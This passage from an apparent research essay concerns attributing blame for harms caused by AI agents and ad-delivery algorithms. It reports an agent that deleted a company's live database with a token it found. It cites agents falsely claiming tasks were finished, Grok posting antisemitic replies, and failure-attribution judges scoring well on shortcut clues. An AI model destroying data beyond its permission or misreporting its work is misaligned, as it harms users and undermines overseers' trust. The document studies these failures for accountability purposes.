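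Four days after the deletion, Railway employee Abdelwahab published the company's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts reproduce the same command, so what the agent sent is not in dispute.

They disagree about whether Crane could have limited the token. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know it could delete databases. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. The token's creation record and the screens Railway displayed at the time could settle which options Crane had. But a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Apart from a login system for third-party apps, every option Abdelwahab lists restricts where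 a token works, not what it can do. If Crane needed to manage domains in the live environment, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the database.

Crane first wrote that the backups had vanished with the volume, leaving only a copy three months old. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The outcome to attribute is therefore a serious disruption, not a permanent loss of three months' data. During the disruption, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

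Railway also identifies a design choice that affected the outcome. Its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

It is harder to establish why the agent did it. When Crane asked, it listed the ways it had broken its rules, including "I guessed instead of verifying." Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them. Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting tasks as complete when they were not; one claimed to have deleted a secret that was still recoverable. An investigator can check a confession like this against the system prompt, which would show whether the agent had the rules it quoted, and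 the log of tool calls, which would show what it looked up before acting.

Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. File permissions would show that the agent could read the file, but not whether leaving a token there was careless.

Crane's post does not mention whether Cursor needed a person's approval before it ran commands. *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, describes a separate deletion in May 2026. Cursor's staff asked that user for the auto-run setting, the exact command and the conversation ID. The user had recovered detailed logs even though the deletion had damaged Cursor itself. Logs may not be recoverable in other cases, so it is safer to keep a copy on another machine.

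An investigator must also find out what each setting covers. In another forum thread, *Critical incident*, Cursor explained that its protection for files outside a project applies to editing tools but not to terminal commands. So a record that the protection was on would not show that it could have stopped a deletion.

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article reports no reply from either. The first-hand accounts therefore come from the customer and the cloud provider, and each had reason to stress the other's mistakes.

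### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

A log of every prompt also contains whatever private information people typed, and each company that holds a copy gives thieves another target. In November 2026, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* described a breach involving data that Cursor stored and shared, which began when an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to another company, Fireworks. Reid and colleagues suggest having agents work with placeholders while separate software holds the real names and numbers. Logs could use the same method, so investigators could follow events without reading customers' details. But the records have to keep some private facts. If the platform removed every viewer's sex, nobody could detect that women weren't seeing the warehouse ad.

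Logging also costs money, which may favor larger firms and slow the release of useful systems. Hu and colleagues reject this objection, arguing that the real barrier to using agents is a lack of trust, and that good records would build trust. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but a small agency would pay the full cost of its logs and get only a fraction of the benefit. Hu and colleagues make the same point about safety testing, where each firm does best by spending nothing unless rules require it. One compromise is to keep short entries with identities, versions, times and results for years, delete the full text after a few months, and suspend deletion as soon as someone complains.

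Rival advertisers will object that their bids are trade secrets, but an investigator needs to know only how much more they bid for women than for men in the auctions that the warehouse ad entered. The platform could calculate that figure and release only the total. A loose precedent is a 2025 trial by the bank-messaging network Swift, cited by Reid and colleagues, in which thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But if the platform's own rules may have contributed to the harm, an independent examiner should also do the calculation, and would need to see the individual bids under a duty to keep them confidential.

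## Finding the step or setting that made the difference

Once the records are secured, an investigator can look for the cause in two ways. She can read the transcript (the log of everything the agents wrote and did) and judge where the run went wrong. Or she can restore the system to an earlier state, change one thing, and see whether the outcome changes. Reading takes little effort and works for any run with a good log. Rerunning takes more effort and needs a working copy of the system, but it lets her test a cause that she could only suspect from reading.

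### The decisive error step

Research on failure attribution usually looks for the decisive error step, which is the earliest step at which a single correction would have turned failure into success. Suppose someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one and lets the agents carry on from there. Let Y(t) equal 1 if the run then succeeds and 0 if it still fails. The decisive step is

t* = min{t : Y(t) = 1}

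and the agent that acted at t* is the "responsible agent," in the causal sense only.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with everything it needed. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, and treated the film just below it as part of the top ten. At step 19, the system answered five, when the correct count was six.

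This definition is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among several corrections that would each have worked. Like that test, it fails under overdetermination. If either of two errors would have ruined a run on its own, the run has no decisive step. The definition also fits the warehouse ad poorly, because every bid followed the agency's settings, so none was an error, and correcting one bid would have changed at most one view. In such cases the investigator has to test settings instead of steps.

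### How well AI judges read transcripts

Because transcripts can be very long, researchers have tried using a language model, called a judge, to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the agent and step. Judges read the whole transcript at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowed the search to one half. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

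Scores have since risen a good deal. In 2026, Deng and colleagues reached 72.3% for identifying the agent and 52.7% for the exact step. Their method maps which earlier outputs each step used, then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and works backward through the handoffs between agents. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it scored 69.6% and 46.2%. Part of the improvement comes from newer models, since the same judge scored 65.8% and 28.3% when it read the whole transcript at once with no special method. Luo and colleagues also gave the judges the right answer to each task, which someone investigating a real failure may not have.

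The step that caused a failure is still hard to find in long runs. Luo and colleagues tested methods on 1,140 failures that averaged 156 steps, this time without giving them the right answers. The best method found the exact step in 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%. A judge's answer about a run that long is a lead to investigate, and it would be rash to blame a company based on it.

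Human labels are slow to produce and can be wrong. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoid them in *Who&When Pro* by creating failures whose cause they already know. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, add an instruction that makes the agent commit one error there, and then let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the same data, Liu and colleagues keep a run only if the error turned success into failure. They built 12,326 labelled failures this way, from 26 existing benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, covering 18 kinds of error.

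Judges do far better on these failures. Deng and colleagues scored 85.4% for the agent and 80.3% for the step on a sample of 300 text runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did better still with a much simpler program, trained to rank steps by the words and letter sequences in them, without using a language model. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the injected failures. On TraceElephant, a set of 218 failures that arose naturally, the same approach found the exact step in 27.1%. Length explains some of this gap, because the injected runs had about six candidate steps each and the natural ones about 27, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

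### When experts disagree about the cause

Even careful human readers often disagree about which steps caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts independently annotated 289 runs to build a benchmark called MP-Bench. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, so she would fault a decision to begin by writing code. Another analyst thought code was a reasonable way to start and would look for the error elsewhere.

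In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made judges look worse than they are because they accepted only one answer and marked other defensible ones wrong. When they asked models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. They suggest ranking steps by the share of experts who fault them, so that developers fix the undisputed errors first.

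The experts in this example disagree at least as much about what the agents should have done as about causes. Rerunning the system could show whether a web search would have rescued the task, but not whether starting with code was an acceptable plan, which depends on the standard the agents had to meet. An investigator who reports a single step should therefore say what she thinks the agent ought to have done there, and whether other readers chose a different step.

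### Judges that rely on the wrong clues

Two audits from October 2026 found that a judge can score well without working out what went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro. The agent normally records its reasoning at each step, but the method used to inject errors left no reasoning after the faulty step. A judge could therefore be right 99.7% of the time by picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself.

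Xu and Gao trained small judges on these labels. The trained judges scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which had no such training. Xu and Gao then wrote plausible reasoning into the later steps and left the error where it was. Judges without the training lost at most 9 percentage points, but the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 because they had mostly learned to recognize a side effect of how the benchmark was made.

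They propose four tests for a benchmark or a judge:

- Show a simple program only part of the transcript, such as one step at a time. If it still finds the labelled step, a high score does not require comparing steps.
- Move the clue but leave the error in place, and see whether the judge's answers change.
- Score the judge separately on the cases where the clue gives the wrong answer.
- Recalculate the results with a different mix of failures or a different scoring rule.

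In the fourth test, which used another benchmark, a word-based program and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall. The program was right on 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. Real investigations deal with natural failures, so the scores on natural errors matter more than the overall tie when choosing a judge.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that an even simpler shortcut, always naming the last step, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data. They had agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, then used replay to look for an action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In the rest, the agent had just stopped too early, and the label was placed by convention at the point where it stopped,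 at or near the end of the run. On the 66 failures that replay could confirm, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Duan and colleagues, however, found the rule right in fewer than 1% of 126 failures from the original Who&When.

*VERSE* (2026), a study that reran recorded coding tasks, found that reading a transcript identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it. Judges also improve when they can run code and tests. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the best results came from a judge that could do this in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the working environment. Its verdicts agreed with human ones almost as well as humans agreed with each other.

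### Rerunning from an earlier state

A rerun tests whether a suspected step or setting made a difference. The procedure is:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspected step, including its files, its databases and the messages the agent had seen.
2. Change one thing, such as an action, a message or a permission.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end without help.
4. Repeat this several times, because language models choose their words partly at random.
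5. Do the same from the same point with nothing changed, and compare the results.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that restarting the whole task costs more and that the new run may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Keeping the earlier steps fixed removes that source of confusion.

The unchanged control matters because some agents succeed on a second try anyway, and without it an investigator would credit those successes to whatever she had changed. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed. When they returned to a random step and had the agent repeat its original action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

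Canale and Soulis subtract them. If a′ is the replacement for the original action aₜ at step t, and each version runs k times, the "causal repair" is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here Yⱼ is 1 if run j succeeds and 0 if it fails, so ρ is the success rate with the change minus the success rate without it. They used k = 5 and asked 13 models to diagnose each failure and propose one replacement action. Grok 4.7's replacements raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points on average, but the differences among the models were too small to rank them with confidence.

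In one case, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different repairs, including these:

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes without it | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a corrected email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
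| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The control shows that changing the refund made matters worse, because the agent often recovered when the refund wasn't changed. Without the control, the change would have looked useless rather than harmful.

Five repeats are few for a single case. If looking up the order had no effect and three of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, all three would still be among the five changed runs one time in twelve. That may be good enough for a programmer deciding what to fix, but a court or regulator would want more runs.

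*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that restarting from a frozen state does not prove a cause by itself. Even with repeats and controls, the investigator has to look for confounders, meaning other differences between the two sets of runs that could explain the result. For instance, if she runs the changed version on Monday and the control on Friday, an update to the model in between could produce the whole effect.

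### Changing what the agent has seen

People often explain an agent's failure by blaming something in its history. For example, if an office's purchasing agent stopped ordering paper, someone might blame an earlier message that wrongly reported a full cupboard. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes four ways to test such a claim. In each, the investigator freezes the system partway through a run and changes only the history that the agent can see.

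| Change to the history | In the paper example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Heal it | Correct the message | Whether the agent orders paper once the error is gone |
| Swap the source | Keep the words but attribute them to the office manager instead of another agent | Whether the agent trusted the message because of who sent it |
| Insert a placebo | Replace the message with harmless text of the same length | Whether the content mattered, or only the length of the history |
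| Inject an error | Put the false message into a run that did not have it | Whether the message can produce the failure |

Earlier experiments that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite suggest that such changes can have large effects. In one, researchers presented a model with false claims from its own reasoning, word for word, as if they came from a user or a tool. The model openly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In another, researchers replaced the record of 80 rounds of a social-dilemma game with invented cooperative rounds, and one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

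Removing an error from an agent's history doesn't undo what the error changed in the world. If an agent wrongly cancels an order and then mentions the cancellation, an investigator can delete the mention, but the order is still cancelled. She would then be testing only how reading about the mistake affected what the agent did next, and in a situation that was very unlikely to arise. To measure the full effect of the cancellation, she has to restart from before it happened.

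### Checking that the restored state is faithful

The accuracy of a replay depends on the accuracy of the copy it starts from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which software tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script replaced the language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They restored each state five times and checked that the copies were identical by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data changes.

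The five copies of each state behaved identically in all 24 cases, but that agreement did not prove that the method worked. The copies departed from the original live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The error came from the random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. A computer typically draws such numbers from a long sequence determined by a starting value, called a seed. The snapshots did not record the live run's position in its sequence, so all five copies started from the same wrong position and agreed with one another but not with the live run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, every copy matched the live run.

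At least one comparison therefore has to be with the original run, or with a separate run that repeats the original steps from the beginning, and not just between copies. Checking only the final result is not enough either, because it was the same in every case in this test, even where the steps along the way differed. The experiment used no language model, so it does not show how much such a mismatch would change a real agent's decisions. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier study of this kind that had measured and reported how often its restored runs matched the originals.

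An exact match may be impossible when another company hosts the model, because the same prompt can get different replies. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites work that traces this variation to batching, in which the host processes many customers' requests together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is, and the batching slightly alters the calculations, so a reply can change at a busy hour. The investigator can instead compare failure rates across many runs. If restored but unchanged runs fail about as often as the original system did, within a margin she set beforehand, she can use them as a baseline.

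### A repair may not be the original cause

Canale and Soulis caution that their score gives credit for an intervention that fixes a failure, which may or may not be the earliest cause. In the late-delivery case, a corrected email at step 43 and a lookup at step 34 both helped, but the scores don't measure which was closer to where the trouble began.

The PocketOS deletion shows why this matters for responsibility. A replay that added the 48-hour delay missing from Railway's older interface would probably score as a complete repair. The missing delay was a but-for cause of the disruption, though it did not make the agent decide to delete anything. A replay that removed the access token or changed the agent's instructions would test how the deletion came about.

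So an investigator should try several repairs, at different steps and under different parties' control. A single successful repair shows that one party could have prevented the harm, but not whether others could have too, or whether any of them should have.

### Testing instructions: Grok in July 2025

The same approach works for settings. To test an instruction, the investigator deletes it from the system prompt, gives the model the same inputs, and compares the replies. Engineers call this an ablation.

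In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, PolitiFact reported. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company dated the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update accidentally restored outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

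xAI explained how it found the ones responsible in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. It ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

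This is better evidence than a guess from reading the posts, and the explanation is plausible. But xAI did not report how many posts it tried, how often the replies were still offensive with each line removed, or whether it tested the lines both separately and together. These details matter because more than one line may have been enough on its own to cause the offensive replies, in which case removing one line at a time would make each look harmless. Three lines have eight possible combinations, so testing every one on 50 posts, five times each, would take 2,000 replies, a modest number for a company that runs its own model.

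The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. Removing lines from the prompt cannot show that the model was not at fault, because the model stays the same throughout. Another model given the same three lines might have refused to praise Hitler. To find out, xAI would have had to keep the instructions and change the model. The threads also contributed, since an instruction to match the tone of a post does most harm when the post is hateful. The prompt and the model may both have been necessary, as with the warehouse ad, where neither the model nor the settings did any harm alone.

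The choice of test inputs can also hide an effect. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction that limited how much its Claude models wrote between actions and in final replies. Weeks of internal tests had found no problem, according to InfoQ (2026). After users noticed a decline in quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of ablations, which linked the instruction to a 3% drop. It removed the instruction four days after adding it. The earlier tests had apparently included too few of the tasks that the instruction affected.

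### What a causal claim should report

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. They ask for evidence from a rerun, or from a method that reruns have already validated, and a measurement of how closely the rerun reproduced the original. The checklist below applies the same idea to steps and settings, and also lists what a claim based on reading alone should include.

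1. State the outcome, the suspected cause, and what would have been there instead.
2. Say whether the evidence comes from reading, rerunning or both.
3. For a reading, give the judge's accuracy on natural failures of similar length, compare it with a simple rule such as always naming the last step, and list other steps that reasonable readers chose.
4. For a rerun, list what the investigator restored, including the model version and the position of any random sequence, and how often unchanged restored runs matched the original.
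5. Describe the one thing that changed, and say whether it was in the agent's history, in the world around it, or in its settings.
6. Give the number of runs with and without the change, the results of each, and the margin of error.
7. Describe the test inputs and how the investigator chose them.
8. Where several causes may overlap, report what happened when the investigator removed them together as well as separately.
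9. Say whether the result identifies where the failure began or only a change that would have prevented it.

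## Measuring what an ad auction adds

Rerunning an ad auction, like rerunning an agent, requires a working copy. No outsider has one, because the result depends on the platform's model and every other advertiser's bids. Researchers have therefore studied these auctions as ordinary customers, buying ads, changing one thing at a time, and reading the platform's reports on who saw each ad.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, distinguish four sources of delivery skew:

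- the advertiser's targeting, which limits who can see the ad;
- the platform's delivery algorithm, including its predictions of who will respond;
- the advertiser's objective, such as views or clicks;
- conditions that neither of them controls, such as rivals' bids, the time of day and who is online.

A researcher chooses her own targeting, objective, budget and ad, but she cannot change the platform's model or a rival's bid. She has to hold those constant and infer their effects.

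### Competitive spillover

Competitive spillover occurs when one advertiser's demand for certain people affects who sees another advertiser's ad. Suppose 100 women and 100 men open a page, and two advertisers bid for the ad space on it. An employer bids 5 cents for every view. A clothing shop bids 8 cents for people it expects to buy something and 3 cents for everyone else. The higher bidder wins and pays the losing bid.

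| Viewers | Employer's bid | Shop's bid | Ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 women | 5 cents | 3 cents | Job |
| 70 women | 5 cents | 8 cents | Clothes |
| 80 men | 5 cents | 3 cents | Job |
| 20 men | 5 cents | 8 cents | Clothes |

The job ad reaches 80 men and 30 women, so women are 27% of its audience, although the employer bid the same amount for everyone. The employer pays $3.30. It could reach all 200 people by bidding 9 cents, but the extra 90 views would cost 8 cents each and raise the total to $10.50. Raising the bid only for women would be cheaper, but ad platforms in the United States do not let employers target job ads by gender, as Corpus and Koenecke note in *Into the Unknown* (2026).

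The shop does not want to keep women from the job and may not know the employer exists. In the warehouse case, this is the table row where only R is present and women get 40% of the views. Both examples keep the rivals' bids fixed, but real bidding programs may react to one another or even learn to collude.

### Fair bidders, unfair result

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that spillover can produce an unfair result even when every advertiser meets a strict standard of fairness. The standard is individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. Let p(u) and p(v) be the chances that an advertiser bids on two people, u and v, and let D(u, v) measure how much they differ for that task, from 0 to 1. The advertiser is fair if, for every pair of people,

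|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Each task has its own D, because two people can be equally qualified for a job and still differ as customers for household goods.

Suppose Ann and Ben are equally qualified, so the employer must bid on both with the same probability, say 0.8. A household-goods seller bids on Ann with probability 0.6 and on Ben with probability 0.2, which is fair if they differ that much as customers. The seller wins when both advertisers bid, so Ann sees the job ad with probability (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32, and Ben with probability (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64.

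If the employer bids on each person with probability q, the difference between their chances of seeing the job ad is q times the gap between the seller's bidding probabilities. This difference disappears only if the seller treats them alike or the employer never bids. Dwork and Ilvento extend the argument to any rule for choosing between two bidders, proving that for any two tasks on which people differ, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce an unfair allocation. They do not prove that every pair will, but they expect the problem to be common.

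Even if an investigator finds that the agency's agent bids evenly for men and women, the ad may still reach them unevenly. Conversely, Dwork and Ilvento show that components that look unfair separately can sometimes make a fair system.

They also warn that an employer reaching too few women can raise its bids for women generally and still miss some of them. Suppose household-goods sellers bid most for new mothers. The employer's higher bids reach more women who are not mothers, so the totals for men and women may now match. But the sellers still outbid the employer for mothers, who do not see the job. The employer may have no lawful way to find out who is a mother, in which case its own data could not show that mothers are missing.

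### The first audits

In 2019 the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published a test of an ad for careers in science and technology. They had meant the targeting to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports that women outnumbered men on Facebook and clicked on the ad more often. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women's higher click rates made them more expensive to reach, so the ad lost more of its auctions for women. Their results ruled out the advertiser's targeting as the cause of the gap and made a lack of interest among women an unlikely one, but did not separate the effect of rivals' bids from that of the platform's predictions.

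Ali and colleagues set out to do that on Facebook. To test the market's effect, they ran the same ad to the same target audience, changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. Spillover would produce this pattern, because a small budget buys the cheaper views and women's views cost more. But they could not see the rival bids that presumably explain the budget's effect. Facebook also decides how to spread a budget over the day, which might account for part of the difference.

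They then kept the budget fixed and changed the ad. A bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad's was over 90% female. Most of this difference came from the pictures. When the ads had only a link, with no text, headline or picture, the audiences were 48% and 40% male.

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook learned from early viewers' clicks or its software classified the pictures before anyone responded. They made photographs 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but the file still contained the image data. Among all US users, the invisible pictures that were stereotypically masculine reached an audience about 58% male, while the stereotypically feminine ones reached an audience about 44% male. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so the test separated the effect of Facebook's automated image classification from that of users'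 behavior, though it did not show how the classifier worked.

Last, they advertised eleven kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The ads ran at the same time, targeted the same audience, and had the same budget, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. If that competition alone explained who saw the ads, they should all have reached similar audiences.

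This rules out competition as the only cause, but competition may still contribute. If the agency's agent in the warehouse case had still sought clicks but used a model that predicted the same click rate for men and women, the shortfall would have fallen from 30 points to 16 with the rivals' actual bids. Had the rivals bid evenly, the same change would have reduced it from 12 points to 0. A result from paired ads therefore applies to the market in which the researchers ran them, and the same model could have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere.

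### Pairing jobs with similar qualifications

A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. The reply matters in the United States, where employers may advertise according to genuine job qualifications but not according to sex. Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit to test it. They paired jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces:

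| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers |

Each pair ran at the same time to the same audience, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. Any difference in qualifications, competition or time online should then have affected both ads equally. They compared the shares of women among the viewers, s₁ and s₂, with the statistic

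Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views and s is the share of women in both audiences combined. A Z above 1.96 is unlikely to arise by chance. For example, if each ad had 1,000 views and the audiences were 55% and 50% women, Z would be about 2.2. The formula assumes that views are independent, an assumption only the platform can check.

On Facebook, all nine trials had a significant skew that matched the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, eight of nine had no significant skew, and the other had a barely significant skew opposite to the expected direction. The LinkedIn result is less certain because Imana and colleagues were using location to infer gender, and the company withheld the locations of 31% to 43% of viewers in one set of trials.

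Those trials asked the platforms to find people likely to act on the ad, so Facebook might say it was following the advertiser's instructions. Imana and colleagues therefore ran the Facebook ads again and asked only for as many viewers as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven of nine trials still showed a significant skew. The advertiser's objective had contributed to the skew but was not its only source.

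This is good evidence that qualifications alone don't explain how Facebook's algorithm delivered the ads. It doesn't show which part of the algorithm was responsible, or rule out that women were more interested in driving for Instacart than for Domino's, since equal qualifications don't imply equal interest.

### The small-business campaign

Audits like these use voter lists and specially designed ads, which most advertisers cannot afford. Corpus and Koenecke instead studied a live campaign on Google Search. A US state agency was advertising grants and advice for people starting businesses, and it wanted to reach men and women equally. An outside marketing firm told Google to maximize clicks in one version of the campaign and conversions in another. Conversions were further clicks on useful links within the agency's website.

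Over 31 weeks in 2024, users whom Google labelled male received 55.0% of the click-maximizing ad's views, not counting views by users of unknown gender. They received 48.6% of the other version's views, and that version's gender balance shifted from week to week. The two versions differed only in bidding strategy, which suggests that the advertiser's objective mattered.

Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause of the male skew. They note that men clicked more often, so sending the ad to men would have raised the number of clicks. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, by contrast, women clicked more but saw the ad less. On Google, users' behavior may also have contributed more directly. A search ad appears only when someone types a relevant phrase, so if more men were searching for business advice, even an algorithm that ignored gender would show the ad to more men. The agency compared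 its results with the state's population, which does not separate the two explanations.

### United States v. Meta

The most developed legal response to delivery skew concerns housing. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's page on the case, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who received housing ads. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. It also stopped offering housing advertisers its Special Ad Audience tool and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, or VRS. Because the case settled, no court decided how much of the skew came from Meta's predictions and how much from competition.

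Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how VRS works:

1. Meta identifies the people who fit the ad's targeting and have recently seen ads on its services. It calculates each group's share of all the ad views those people received in the past 30 days, called the eligible ratio.
2. While the ad runs, Meta measures each group's share of the ad's own views, called the delivery ratio.
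3. It calculates the variance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios across all groups.
4. A machine-learning model raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular viewers to shrink the variance.

The model uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but does not receive the viewer's race or gender. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

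If VRS applied to the warehouse ad and the eligible ratio were 50% for each sex, the variance would be ½ × (|0.5 − 0.2| + |0.5 − 0.8|) = 0.30, the same as the 30-point shortfall. Meta scores an ad by multiplying the bid by the predicted response rate and adding a quality score. Suppose the warehouse ad's bid for a woman's click is $1.00, the predicted rate is 0.02 and the quality score is 0.01, for a total of 0.03. A rival ad that scores 0.035 would beat it. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total becomes 0.04 and the warehouse ad wins.

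The correction works whether the low score came from a skewed prediction or a high rival bid, so regulators did not need to determine the cause before requiring a remedy. Under this correction, the advertiser also pays for a gap it may have done nothing to cause.

The settlement specified what share of ads had to stay within set variance limits. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, for example, 91.7% had to have a gender variance of 10% or less, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit for race. Guidehouse, a firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked compliance using summary data that Meta supplied.

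### What the system achieved

Imana and colleagues independently tested VRS in 36 pairs of campaigns. Both campaigns in a pair ran the same ad, for products such as hair care, golf or college courses, but the researchers labelled one as housing to switch VRS on. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them VRS brought it below 5%. Gender variance was below 5% in most cases even without VRS.

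These figures may make the system look somewhat better than it is. Only Meta knows the true eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that had VRS on. This assumes VRS works and places the baseline in the middle of the VRS results. The paired ads also went to separate audiences, where competition may have differed. The tests isolate the effect of VRS less cleanly than switching it on and off inside Meta's own system would, although repeating them on three audiences helps.

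With VRS on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. This is called leveling down, because the gap closes without either group gaining. This problem also occurs outside Meta. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

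The targets also had gaps. They counted views rather than people, so an ad seen once by each of 100 men and 100 times by one woman would have zero gender variance. They also gave small campaigns the same weight as large ones. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views, so a platform could meet an 81% target while exempting the ads that account for most views. Imana and colleagues say the terms allowed this but do not claim that Meta did it.

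Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, which matters most for a case like the warehouse ad. VRS seemed to do much less for these ads than for housing ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the share was 55% to 60%, not far from the 60% to 65% with VRS off. They tested only one ad on three audiences, so the comparison does not establish how VRS treats job ads generally.

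When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said court oversight would continue through June 27, 2026. Corpus and Koenecke, who presented their work at a conference the week oversight was due to end, describe VRS as still operating. Unless the court extended its oversight, Meta has not had to show a court or an outside reviewer since that date that the system is running or meeting its targets.

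### Rulings on job ads and later cases

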